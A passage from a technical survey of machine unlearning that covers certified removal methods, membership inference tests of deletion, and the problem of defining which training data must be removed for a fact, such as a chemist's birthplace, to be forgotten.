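The proofs so far require a loss with a single minimum, or at least a convex loss that regularisation can give a single minimum. A language model's loss is not convex, and swapping neurons alone produces an enormous number of equally good sets of parameters. A Newton step from the current parameters is meant to reach a nearby minimum, whereas retraining from a new random start may end somewhere else. Regularisation doesn't solve this problem, and recent work still depends on it. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026), the bound on the number of passes through the data grows without limit as the regularisation coefficient approaches zero.

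The Newton formula also assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. Developers of large language models usually stop training well before that, when they have used up their planned compute.

Bounded gradients are easier to achieve. Nobody has a useful theoretical limit on a language model's gradients, but a developer can impose one by clipping, which scales down any gradient longer than a chosen length.

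A model's size is a bigger obstacle for storage than for deletion capacity. For the seven billion parameters of the small Llama 2, $d^{1/4}$ is about 290, so Sekhari and colleagues' formula, if it applied, would still allow the deletion of one record in 290 (again ignoring constants). But their method stores the Hessian, which has $d^2$ entries. At two bytes each, Llama 2's would fill about 100 million terabytes. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) extends Newton removal beyond models with far fewer parameters than training records, using one or two Newton steps followed by noise. This addresses one feature of large models, but a Newton step still requires curvature information.

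The developer must also have the retained data or some summary of it. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that the model and the forget set alone may not be enough, because different datasets can produce the same model yet require different results after the same deletion. For example, a developer who has kept only a mean of 4 can't tell what the mean should become when a record of 10 is deleted. It should be 2 if the data were 1, 2, 3 and 10, but −2 if they were −2 and 10. A count of the records would have been enough to calculate the new mean. The paper concludes that models meant for this kind of unlearning may have to retain more information about their training data than ordinary models do.

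According to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), most practical unlearning methods for language models rely on gradients from the forget set, often with a similar amount of other text to preserve general ability, while certified methods typically need more than this or place conditions on the original training. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) notes that the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ framework often doesn't apply to language models, and that most unlearning research on them relies on empirical tests.

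### Certificates for neural networks

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gives a certificate that requires no assumptions about the loss, including convexity. Earlier certificates for non-convex models required a smooth loss, and often a known limit on how fast its slope could change, which is hard to calculate for a modern network.

One method for certified removal is noisy fine-tuning. The developer first shrinks the parameter vector, if necessary, so that its length is below a fixed limit. A model trained with the forget set and one trained without it must then lie within a known distance of each other. The developer continues training on the retain set only, clipping each gradient and adding Gaussian noise to the parameters at every step. Clipping limits how much further apart the two models can move in a step, and the noise makes them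 harder to distinguish until they satisfy the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ bound. Ordinary training on the retain set then recovers lost performance.

In one run on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, thirty noisy steps reduced accuracy to almost nothing. Within about one epoch (a full pass through the data), accuracy recovered to above that of a model retrained for the same time. The network had 20,000 parameters, and the forget set was a tenth of the data. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the main version of the method needed 10 epochs to reach 40% accuracy, while retraining needed 18. It needed 23 epochs to reach 50%, while retraining needed 30. Koloskova and colleagues also certified a three-layer network on top of a frozen public one, ResNet-18, but the reduction in epochs was smaller. On a version of the task with 100 categories, this network needed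 32 epochs to reach 60%, while retraining needed 34.

The noise does more damage in larger networks because it is added to every parameter. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is $141\sigma$ for the 20,000-parameter network and about $84{,}000\sigma$ for Llama 2. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) tested the method on ViT-Tiny, a small image model with a more modern design. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further training steps didn't restore it.

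Dolgova and Stich also found a more basic problem, which is that the certificate holds for any two starting models, including a fully trained model and a random one. If a few steps of noisy fine-tuning reliably turned the trained model into an accurate one, they would have to work nearly as well from the random start, which would be a fast way to train from scratch. A method with a guarantee this general therefore can't reliably be both accurate and much faster than retraining. The argument seems to extend to the ordinary training that follows, since that doesn't use the forget set either. So part of the time that Koloskova and colleagues saved may have had little to do with what the old model had learned.

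Dolgova and Stich respond with two changes. They divide the parameters into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, so that each noisy step disturbs only part of the model. They also estimate the distance between the two starting models, instead of assuming the worst case, by training ten pairs of models with and without a typical forget set. In a test that deleted one of CIFAR-10's ten categories, their method reached 83.4% accuracy on new images in under a minute, while retraining reached 86.1% in 46 minutes. Their largest network, a ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters, compared with seven billion in the small Llama 2.

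The certificate holds only if the estimate is right. If the two models are further apart than the developer thinks, the stated $\varepsilon$ is too low. The developer can reuse the estimate for similar requests and recalculate $\varepsilon$ if a better estimate becomes available. But somebody has to train the ten pairs first, and a developer who could afford to train a large language model twenty times would have little need for unlearning.

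In *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) relax the need for retained data. They compute the curvature of the loss from a surrogate dataset that resembles the original, take a Newton step, and add more noise the less alike the two datasets are. On three collections of photographs, linear classifiers unlearned this way came within 1.5 percentage points of retraining. The proof requires strong convexity, so they replaced a neural network with a linear approximation to apply the method to it. A developer who no longer has the original data can't calculate how closely the surrogate resembles it and must estimate this from the model. Basaran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may then be weaker. They also tuned the constants in their formula for each experiment, which they say may make the certificates approximate.

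### Privacy as advance deletion

*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proves that differential privacy, which does not require convexity either, is sufficient for certified unlearning. A developer with a differentially private model can therefore answer a request to delete one record without changing the model.

Guaranteeing removal can greatly reduce accuracy. Guo and colleagues trained a fully private network to read house numbers and got 22.7% accuracy at $\varepsilon \approx 0.1$. When they made only the feature extractor private and used Newton removal for the last layer, accuracy was 71.2%.

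The guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. Removing one record can change an outcome's probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Removing a second can change it by the same factor again, so the standard bound for $k$ records is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for one record, $\delta = 0$, and an outcome with a probability of 1% after retraining.

| Records deleted | $\varepsilon$ for the group | Largest factor | Highest probability the bound allows |
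|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 40 | 4 | 55 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100 | about $10^{43}$ | practically 100% |

If the chemist asked for all forty documents that mention Trieste to be deleted, a model that seemed very private would offer almost no assurance. For a thousand documents, the bound rules out practically nothing. A non-zero $\delta$ weakens the guarantee further, because it grows to $k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta$ for $k$ records under the formula that Koloskova and colleagues use. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this reaches 22 for a hundred records, and a $\delta$ of 1 or more rules out nothing.

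These are worst cases. The real effect of deleting forty documents could be much smaller, but the certificate doesn't establish this. A developer could protect groups of forty from the start by using an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0025 per document, but this requires more noise. Methods applied after the deletion request avoid the problem, because by then the developer knows what to leave out. In the 100-category test, private training with a weak group guarantee of $\varepsilon = 50$ never got above 20% accuracy in 50 epochs, while noisy fine-tuning passed 60% with a stronger guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$.

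Even so, researchers have used differential privacy to obtain a formal guarantee for a language model. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) first trains the model on text protected by differential privacy. When a deletion request arrives, the developer starts from this protected model. Unlearning then takes about half as much computation as retraining and gives similar performance. The strength of the guarantee depends on the $\varepsilon$ chosen before training. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that such a guarantee can't be added to a language model already in use, and that the noise particularly harms models trained on large and varied text. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) pursues exact deletion in billion-parameter language models instead of an approximate certificate.

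### Records and facts

Every certificate described so far covers the removal of listed records. Some researchers have tried to certify the removal of other things, such as features. The overview *SoK* (2026) mentions a method in which the developer shuffles a feature's values across the dataset and trains the model further on the result. This suits a column in a table, such as income, but not a birthplace mentioned in the middle of an interview, because there is no column of values to shuffle.

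*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) comes closer to the newer kind of request by setting an upper limit on the probability that an image generator will produce a forbidden concept. The method measures how often the concept gets through, both when the system processes the prompt and when it generates the image. It then adds margins for sampling error and for mistakes by the classifiers that detect the concept. Under the inequality it uses, a single measurement needs about 23,000 samples for a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence. The resulting certificate covers only output suppression, so it would hold equally well for a generator that retained everything it learned from the relevant pictures but no longer produced the concept.

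Certified removal has the opposite limitation. Suppose the chemist's developer achieves a perfect certificate for removing the old website ($\varepsilon = \delta = 0$), and 98% of models retrained without it would still answer "Trieste" because of the other 39 documents. Then 98% of unlearned models must also answer "Trieste". A looser certificate would leave the developer some room to make that answer less common.

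## What can membership inference show about deletion?

Researchers still cannot produce certificates of deletion for most large neural networks, so they usually test for deletion instead of proving it. The standard test is membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to predict whether a given record was in its training data. If the predictions about deleted records are no better than chance, the deletion seems to have worked, but a poor test could give the same result.

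### Guessing what a model trained on

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. Someone trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give an attacker a record from the training data (a member) or a fresh record from the same source (a non-member). The attacker can query the model and must guess which kind of record it is.

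The simplest attack labels every record whose loss is below some threshold a member, because training lowers the loss on members and so they tend to have lower losses than non-members. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker labels members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker labels members. Raising the threshold increases both. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the attack. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member than a randomly chosen non-member does. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

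Carlini and colleagues tried the loss attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy. On an even mix of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it was most confident, only 48% were members. When the false positive rate was held to 0.1%, it found no members. An ordinary cat photograph has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, so a low loss may only mean that the record is easy to classify.

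Average scores hide this kind of failure. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only the first threatens privacy. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

Their own attack, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, allows for how easy each record is. The attacker trains many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that some include the record and some don't. This gives two sets of losses for the same record. The attacker fits a bell curve to each set and calculates how much more probable the target model's loss, $\ell$, is under one curve than under the other:

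$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained with the record})}{p(\ell \mid \text{trained without it})}$$

Suppose an attack uses a score that rises as the loss falls. For the cat photograph mislabelled "chair", the score might average 4 in models trained with the photograph and 0 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target model scores 3, $\Lambda$ is $e^{4}$, or about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. For an ordinary cat photograph, the averages might be 5.2 and 5.0, with the same standard deviation. A target model that scores 5.5 then gives a $\Lambda$ of only 1.08, although its score is higher. At low false positive rates, LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

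### From a failed attack to a claim of deletion

An attacker who wants to test deletion has a slightly different task, which is to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one by how each handles a deleted record. This connects directly to approximate unlearning. If a procedure achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning, then the error rates of any attack, however clever, must satisfy

$$\text{FPR} + e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FNR} \ge 1 - \delta$$

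and the same inequality with the two rates swapped. FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of cases that the attacker misses. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0$ and equal error rates, both rates must be at least 47.5%, so the attacker can be right at most 52.5% of the time. Conversely, an attack that is right 80% of the time, with equal error rates, shows that $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$.

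A successful attack therefore refutes a claim that the unlearned model closely matches a retrained one, but a failed attack doesn't confirm the claim, because a better attack might have succeeded. Researchers who proposed unlearning methods for classifiers nevertheless often treated the failure of weak attacks as evidence of deletion.

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the choice of test matters. Most earlier tests applied a single decision rule to every record. The paper compared the best of these with U-LiRA, a version of the likelihood-ratio attack that builds a separate rule for each record, using models that unlearned the record and models that were never trained on it.

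The experiment used 256 classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. Each unlearning method was applied to every classifier once for each of 40 forget sets of 200 images, which produced 10,240 unlearned models per method. Half of these served as reference models and half as targets. For each image, U-LiRA used 128 reference models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

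Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After the two most successful unlearning methods, the single-rule attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks close to full deletion. U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times as large. For instance, if the single-rule attack had been right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would have been right 58% to 62% of the time.

The averages also hid the harm that unlearning did to some people. Every method made some of the deleted images easier to identify. Some methods did the same to images that nobody had asked to delete. Under one method, the attack became more accurate on nearly 70% of the retained images. Hayes and colleagues think this is because many methods train further on the retain set, which makes overfitting to it more likely. The attack that needs less compute ranked the unlearning methods in much the same order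 as U-LiRA did, so it may be good enough for choosing between methods, but not for telling a particular person that their photograph is gone.

### The NeurIPS competition

The first large competition on unlearning, held in 2023, used per-record tests. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,121 teams competed to remove people's photographs from a classifier that estimates age from a face. The forget set was about 2% of the training data, and the organisers put all of each person's photographs in either the forget set or the retain set.

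For each entry, the organisers ran the unlearning procedure 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. They recorded each model's confidence in the correct age group for each deleted photograph. For each photograph, they then tried many rules for separating the unlearned models from the retrained ones, and estimated $\varepsilon$ from the error rates of the most successful rule. Each additional 0.5 of $\varepsilon$ halved a photograph's points. The final score also fell if the unlearned model was less accurate than a retrained one on the retain set or on new photographs.

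Before this, the most common measure was probably the "accuracy gap", the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' average accuracy on the forget set. It did detect the failure of the organisers' simple baseline, which only trained further on the retain set and still got 93.6% of the deleted photographs right, compared with 85.6% for retraining. But several methods with similar gaps had very different scores on the per-photograph test. For example, if retrained models reliably get 86 of 100 deleted photographs right and unlearned models get a different set of 86 right, the gap is zero, but anyone who checks individual photographs can tell the models apart.

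Several leading entries beat the established methods, but their developers had tuned them to this score. The entry that scored best on forgetting reset 99% of the network's weights and retrained it on the retain set. It also lost the most points for reduced accuracy.

A drawback of the evaluation is that it requires hundreds of retrained models to check a procedure meant to avoid retraining one. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that developers might test a method thoroughly once and then rely on it for new requests, if there were strong evidence that it works equally well on new data. Their own evidence was mixed. When they applied the leading entries to a collection of handwritten characters with little or no retuning, only some still beat the older methods.

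### Attacks on language models

Early membership inference attacks on language models performed poorly. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, which were trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They drew members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. On the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the AUCs across the whole Pile were between 0.51 and 0.56. Only code from GitHub regularly gave AUCs above 0.6.

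One of the five attacks compared the target model with a reference model, but the reference was an existing language model rather than one trained for the purpose on similar data without the records in question. So it was unclear whether the attacks were weak or there was little evidence of membership to find.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 language models to test membership inference. The models had between 10 million and a billion parameters, and each was trained on a random half of a collection of web text, so true members and non-members came from the same source. This let the researchers run a proper likelihood-ratio attack, using 128 reference models for each attack.

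| Parameters | Passes over the training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1 | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 1 | 0.689 |
| 1,018 million | 1 | 0.553 |
| 44 million | 1, over the full dataset | 0.620 |
| 44 million | 2, over half of it | 0.744 |
| 140 million | 10 | 0.797 |

The first three models trained on an amount of text matched to their size, as is common practice. The attack worked on them, but it never reached 0.7. One reason is how often a model sees each document. The two models with 44 million parameters processed the same total amount of text, but one saw each document twice, and the attack was considerably better at identifying its members. Developers of large language models usually make only about one pass over most of their data, so a typical document contributes to very few training steps. Documents from late in training were also easier to identify than earlier ones, possibly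 because later steps had partly overwritten the earlier documents' influence.

Even the stronger results are unreliable for single documents. For many documents, the attack's classification could change with the order in which the model processed its training data. Of the 1,000 documents that the attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were actually in it.

The attack also identified documents that the model was unlikely to reproduce. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of those 713 members and calculated the probability of the next 50. Even for the document that was easiest to extract, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of generating those next 50 tokens.

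Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a small dataset, leaves much clearer traces. In their 2024 paper, Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 for 15 passes over about 1,300 prompts and responses. They then tried to make the model unlearn 300 of these that they had written themselves, including invented private details, false answers and random strings. U-LiRA's accuracy on the private details and false answers never fell below 80%, however long the unlearning ran.

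If a membership inference attack barely works before deletion, its failure afterwards is weak evidence of deletion. If its AUC on a language model falls from 0.55 to 0.50, the developer might have got a similar result by doing nothing. A convincing test would have to detect the record in the original model and fail to detect it in the unlearned one. For text that a model has seen once, this may require many reference models, and training 128 copies of the smallest Llama 2 model would take over 23 million GPU-hours.

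More recent research looks for signals that take less compute to obtain. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that a text is more likely to be memorised if it is probable under the target model but not under a reference model, since a text that is probable under both is merely easy to predict. Its attack trains no reference model and concentrates on the positions in a text where the target model's top prediction is wrong, because these carry a stronger signal of membership than the positions where it is right.

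### When the same words are everywhere

The other cause of weak results is that it is often unclear what counts as a member. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the seven-word sequences in each non-member document also occurred in the training data. The average was about 33% for Wikipedia articles, 41% for biomedical papers and 77% for code. The model had therefore trained on a good part of the text in many documents classed as non-members.

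When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less with the training data, the simple loss attack's AUC on biomedical papers rose from 0.51 to 0.78. The score rose because the remaining non-members were less like the training data, not because the attack had improved. A similar difference explains at least some of the high scores in earlier research, which often used documents from before a model's training cutoff as members and later ones as non-members. An attack can do well on such a test by detecting new topics and vocabulary instead of membership. Duan and colleagues ran this kind of test on Wikipedia articles and got AUCs of up to 0.80, compared with 0.58 for articles from the same period.

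Duan and colleagues also replaced a few words in members with words of similar meaning. At a threshold where the loss attack wrongly flagged 10% of real non-members, it flagged only about 2.5% of the reworded members, so they looked even less like training data than texts the model had never seen. Duan and colleagues point out that somebody worried about a leak would care about the information itself. Leaking "Product launch in Q2, 2025" would damage a company as much as leaking "Q2 2025 release", whichever wording was in the training data.

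Classifiers have a version of this problem too. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They conclude that an attack can identify a group of similar records that a model has memorised, but can't reliably show which of them the model trained on, a distinction that matters when the request is to delete one record.

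### Can anyone measure the false positive rate?

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a more fundamental objection. Suppose an author claims in court that a company trained a model on their book, because the model's loss on the book is suspiciously low. The court needs to know the false positive rate, which is how often a model trained without the book would have had an equally low loss. Measuring this directly requires training such models. An outsider can't do that for a commercial system, because the training data and procedure are secret and the cost is enormous.

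Testing the model on other texts it is known never to have seen doesn't solve the problem. Later texts differ from earlier ones, as the Wikipedia test showed. Even with perfectly matched texts, the test would measure the error rate for one model across many texts, when the court needs the error rate for one text across many models. Zhang and colleagues imagine a book whose loss is low in half of all models trained without it, while every other unseen text always has a high loss. Tests on the other texts would give a false positive rate of zero, but the rate for this book is 50%.

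Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof that a model trained on particular data. A news site could add a random nine-digit number, called a canary, to each article and later check where the model ranks that number among all the possible ones. If the site drew the number at random and the model never trained on it, the probability that the number ranks among the top $k$ of $N$ possibilities is at most $k/N$. Counting a place in the top 1,000 out of a billion as proof would therefore have a false positive rate of at most one in a million, and nobody has to train another model to establish this. Zhang and colleagues also accept hidden statistical watermarks and the extraction of long passages word for word.

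The objection is weaker when the developer runs the test, because the developer knows the training data and can deliberately hold documents back. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) does this with OLMo 2, a language model with a published training recipe. The researchers pair documents of similar length and difficulty, then flip a coin to decide which one to add to the training data and which to leave out. The omitted documents are therefore true non-members with no difference in date or style. The study also compares four kinds of attacker. One has no reference model, and the others have either an earlier checkpoint of the same model, a model they retrained from the public recipe, or a closely matched control that no real attacker would have.

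This design addresses the complaint about unsuitable non-members. It doesn't fully address Zhang and colleagues' point that an error rate measured on one model and dataset may not hold for a different commercial model. Similarly, according to RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, Ivan Habernal, a researcher on trustworthy language technology, said in October 2026 that membership inference can provide evidence that a book was in the training data, but not definitive proof.

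The safest way to test deletion is to compare the model with one retrained without the deleted texts, because a membership attack's AUC may differ from 0.5 even on the retrained model if the deleted texts and the non-members are different kinds of text. According to Yoon and colleagues, the MUSE benchmark makes this comparison in its privacy test. The RWKU benchmark runs membership attacks without a retrained model, so its results can show that an intervention changed the model's response to certain texts, but not whether the change was the right one.

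### Passing the test and still answering "Trieste"

Suppose that all these difficulties were solved and the chemist's developer had a perfect membership test. The developer deletes the old website from the model, and the test compares the result with models trained on the other 39 documents but not on that page. Those models might give the word "Trieste" in the page's text a probability of 98%, while models trained on the page might give it 98.5%. The difference in loss is about 0.005, far too small to reveal whether the page was in the training data.

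The unlearned model therefore passes the test and still gives the chemist's birthplace. If the test used only the sentence stating the birthplace, the model would probably have passed before the deletion too. A useful signal could come only from parts of the page that appear nowhere else, such as an odd turn of phrase or an old telephone number. A canary on the page would make the test more sensitive to whether the page was in the training data, but not to whether the model still knows the birthplace.

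Zhang and colleagues also use Harry Potter to show that membership inference can flag text a model was never trained on. They imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked the hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A developer then trains a model on Wikipedia and other web pages after removing every excerpt from the novels. The model would still assign the text of the novels a higher probability with "Harry Potter" in it than with "Leo Osborne", because so many other pages discuss Harry Potter. An attacker who compared the two versions would wrongly conclude that the novels were in the training data.

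A developer who wants the model to forget the birthplace faces the opposite problem. If the model reliably fails to say "Trieste" but readily names other chemists' birthplaces, anyone who asks can guess that this one was removed on purpose. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph drew attention to it. A test that looks only for suspiciously low losses would miss the problem and pass the model. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) therefore separates the efficacy of removal from privacy, meaning whether anyone can detect that the unlearned records existed.

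The PaLM 2 experiment shows how easily unlearning can go too far. With one method, two passes of unlearning hid the random strings from Hayes and colleagues' attack quite well. From the third pass onward, the strings became easier to identify again because their losses were so high that they stood out. By the tenth pass, the attack was as accurate as it had been before any unlearning.

Hayes and colleagues then tried to prevent this with the other method. They stopped unlearning a string directly once its probability had fallen to the average for models that had never seen it. The probabilities of many strings kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to assign low probability to every random string. When the unlearning ended, the attack was still right more than 75% of the time.

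## Which data must go for a piece of knowledge to go?

Certificates and membership tests both start from an existing forget set. A developer who wants the model to forget that the chemist was born in Trieste has only that fact, and must first work out which training documents belong in the set. What the model still knows after unlearning depends on how complete the set is.

### Records, patterns and concepts

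In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Bogen and colleagues divide the targets of unlearning into observed information, latent information and higher-order concepts. Observed information is data the developer explicitly gave the model in training, such as the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". The target can be that sentence, the digits alone, or every document that mentions Susan. Latent information appears nowhere in the training data, but a model can derive it. If one document mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model could work out that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Higher-order concepts are complex combinations of the other two, such as Spiderman, Marie Curie, Cubism or the ability to reason mathematically. Cooper and colleagues admit that the line between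 complicated latent information and a higher-order concept is somewhat arbitrary.

Retraining without the target information is a complete instruction only for observed information, because only observed information is a set of records. To remove Spiderman, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture it can identify, but photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween might remain. It could also delete everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might well stop the model from drawing Spiderman, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody wanted to remove. The developer has to choose a boundary between these extremes before it can retrain a model to use for comparison, and Cooper and colleagues think the choice is difficult, if not arbitrary.

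Forty documents state the chemist's birthplace outright, so this case looks easier, but whoever compiles the list still has to decide whether to include documents that only suggest it. A photograph caption might read "outside the family home in Trieste, 1951". It doesn't mention a birth, but many readers would take it as evidence that the chemist was born there.

### The forget set and the complete concept set

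Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate names for the two goals. They call record removal "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for concept removal. To define the latter they introduce the complete concept set, $S^{\text{full}}$, which contains every training record that expresses the concept or behaviour in question. The forget set $S$ is the part of it that the developer has in hand. In the notation used earlier, the goals are

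$$\text{record removal:}\quad U(A(D), S, D) \;\approx\; A(D \setminus S)$$

$$\text{concept removal:}\quad U(A(D), S, D) \;\approx\; A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

where $\approx$ means that nobody could distinguish the two distributions of models. Triantafillou and colleagues deliberately leave open how to measure this. It could be the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ inequalities or something else.

The unlearning procedure $U$ receives the same forget set in both lines but has to match a different model in each. For concept removal, it must therefore generalise from the records it receives to others in the concept set that nobody listed, much as a model generalises from its training examples to new ones. If the forget set contains the whole concept set, the two goals are the same.

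Suppose the developer searches for documents that give the chemist's birthplace and finds 12 of the 40. For record removal, the reference is a model trained on everything except those 12, including the other 28. For concept removal, the reference is a model trained on none of the 40.

The forget set also doesn't determine which concept to remove. Twelve documents about a chemist born in Trieste could be examples of the chemist's birthplace, the chemist, Italian chemists or the city. Each of these has a different complete set of examples, so somebody has to specify which one is meant.

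Triantafillou and colleagues note that researchers studying large language models usually neither control nor know the training data, so the texts in their forget sets may never have been part of it. If none were, $D \setminus S = D$, and record removal would require no change to the model. A researcher who uses such texts to remove knowledge of biological weapons can only be aiming at concept removal or output suppression.

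### How much does one record matter?

Whether the two goals lead to different models in practice depends on how much the records in the forget set influence the model. The memorisation score that Feldman defined in 2020 measures a record's influence on itself. For record $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, it is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

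Here $f$ is a model drawn at random from those that training might produce. Cross-influence, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from a 2025 paper by Kulynych and colleagues, measures how much training on record $i$ affects the model's answer for another record, $j$:

$$\text{xinf}(i, j) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j]$$

Triantafillou and colleagues use these scores to predict what happens when records are removed. Removing a forget set that has little influence on itself or on other records, such as an ordinary cat photograph, leaves the model practically unchanged. If the set strongly influences itself but not other records, like the cat photograph mislabelled "chair", the model stops reproducing the set's recorded labels but otherwise stays the same. If it strongly influences both, as it might if it contained most of the photographs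 of some rare animal, the model also gets worse at records outside the set.

In all these cases, concept removal is meant to produce a model that does no better on the forget set than one that never trained on any example of the concept.

The influence of a set of documents can be far larger than the sum of its members' influences, because when some documents are missing, the others still supply the same fact. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model trained on all 40 documents gives the birthplace as "Trieste" 98% of the time. The rate is still 98% for a model trained on 39 of them, 97% for one trained on 28, and 4% for one trained on none, which has to guess. Each document then has an influence of about zero on the answer, the 12 documents together have an influence of one percentage point, and all 40 together have an influence of 94 points.

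With strong differential privacy, the developer can delete one of these documents with almost no change to the model, but would still have to change it substantially to remove the birthplace. Triantafillou and colleagues add that a membership inference attack might fail on the whole forget set and still succeed on other documents about the same concept.

### Copies that are not quite copies

The figures above are invented, but experiments have shown that language models combine what they learn from different records. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much a slightly altered copy of a passage helps a model memorise the original.

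They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and flipped a coin for each one, adding the passage and several altered copies to a model's further training data only if the coin came up heads. They then ran a membership inference attack on the original passages and recorded its AUC. By repeating the training with different numbers of exact copies, they worked out how many exact copies would produce the same AUC. Dividing that number by the number of altered copies gives a score, $\rho$. If ten altered copies make a passage as easy to detect as six exact copies would, $\rho$ is 0.6.

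These are some of the results for GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Change to the copy | Value compared with an exact copy ($\rho$) |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| 10% of tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10% of tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15% of tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
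| Half of the tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrased by Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.13 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens changed therefore have more effect than one exact copy. Three other small models, from Google, Microsoft and Meta, behaved similarly. If ten websites had each copied the chemist's page with light edits, deleting the original would leave the equivalent of roughly six exact copies in the training data.

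Fluent paraphrases of a passage helped the model memorise the original surprisingly little. Copies with 15% of their tokens replaced at random helped more, even though they were nearly nonsense. The paraphrases that helped most also shared the most word sequences with the original. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory depends mainly on shared tokens and much less on shared meaning, but they caution that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

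The experiment measured memory of a particular wording, so it doesn't show that paraphrases hardly matter for the birthplace. "The chemist, a native of Trieste" may do little to help a model recite the sentence on the chemist's website, but it states the same fact. A developer has to find near copies to remove the wording, and paraphrases as well to remove the fact.

Near copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token collection from which near-identical documents had already been removed. They picked 100 passages that each appeared about 1,000 times word for word. From a search of 5% of the collection, they estimated that each passage had, on average, about 4,000 other versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. These passages were unusually repetitive, but over 700,000 sequences in the collection occur at least 1,000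 times. *Mosaic Memory* (2024), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in the Pile had at least one near copy with no more than four tokens changed.

Developers often look for duplicates by searching for identical runs of 50 tokens. When Shilov and colleagues simulated this on SlimPajama, the search missed about 2,500 near copies per passage, each within 20 edits of the original. A forget set compiled with the same search would miss them too.

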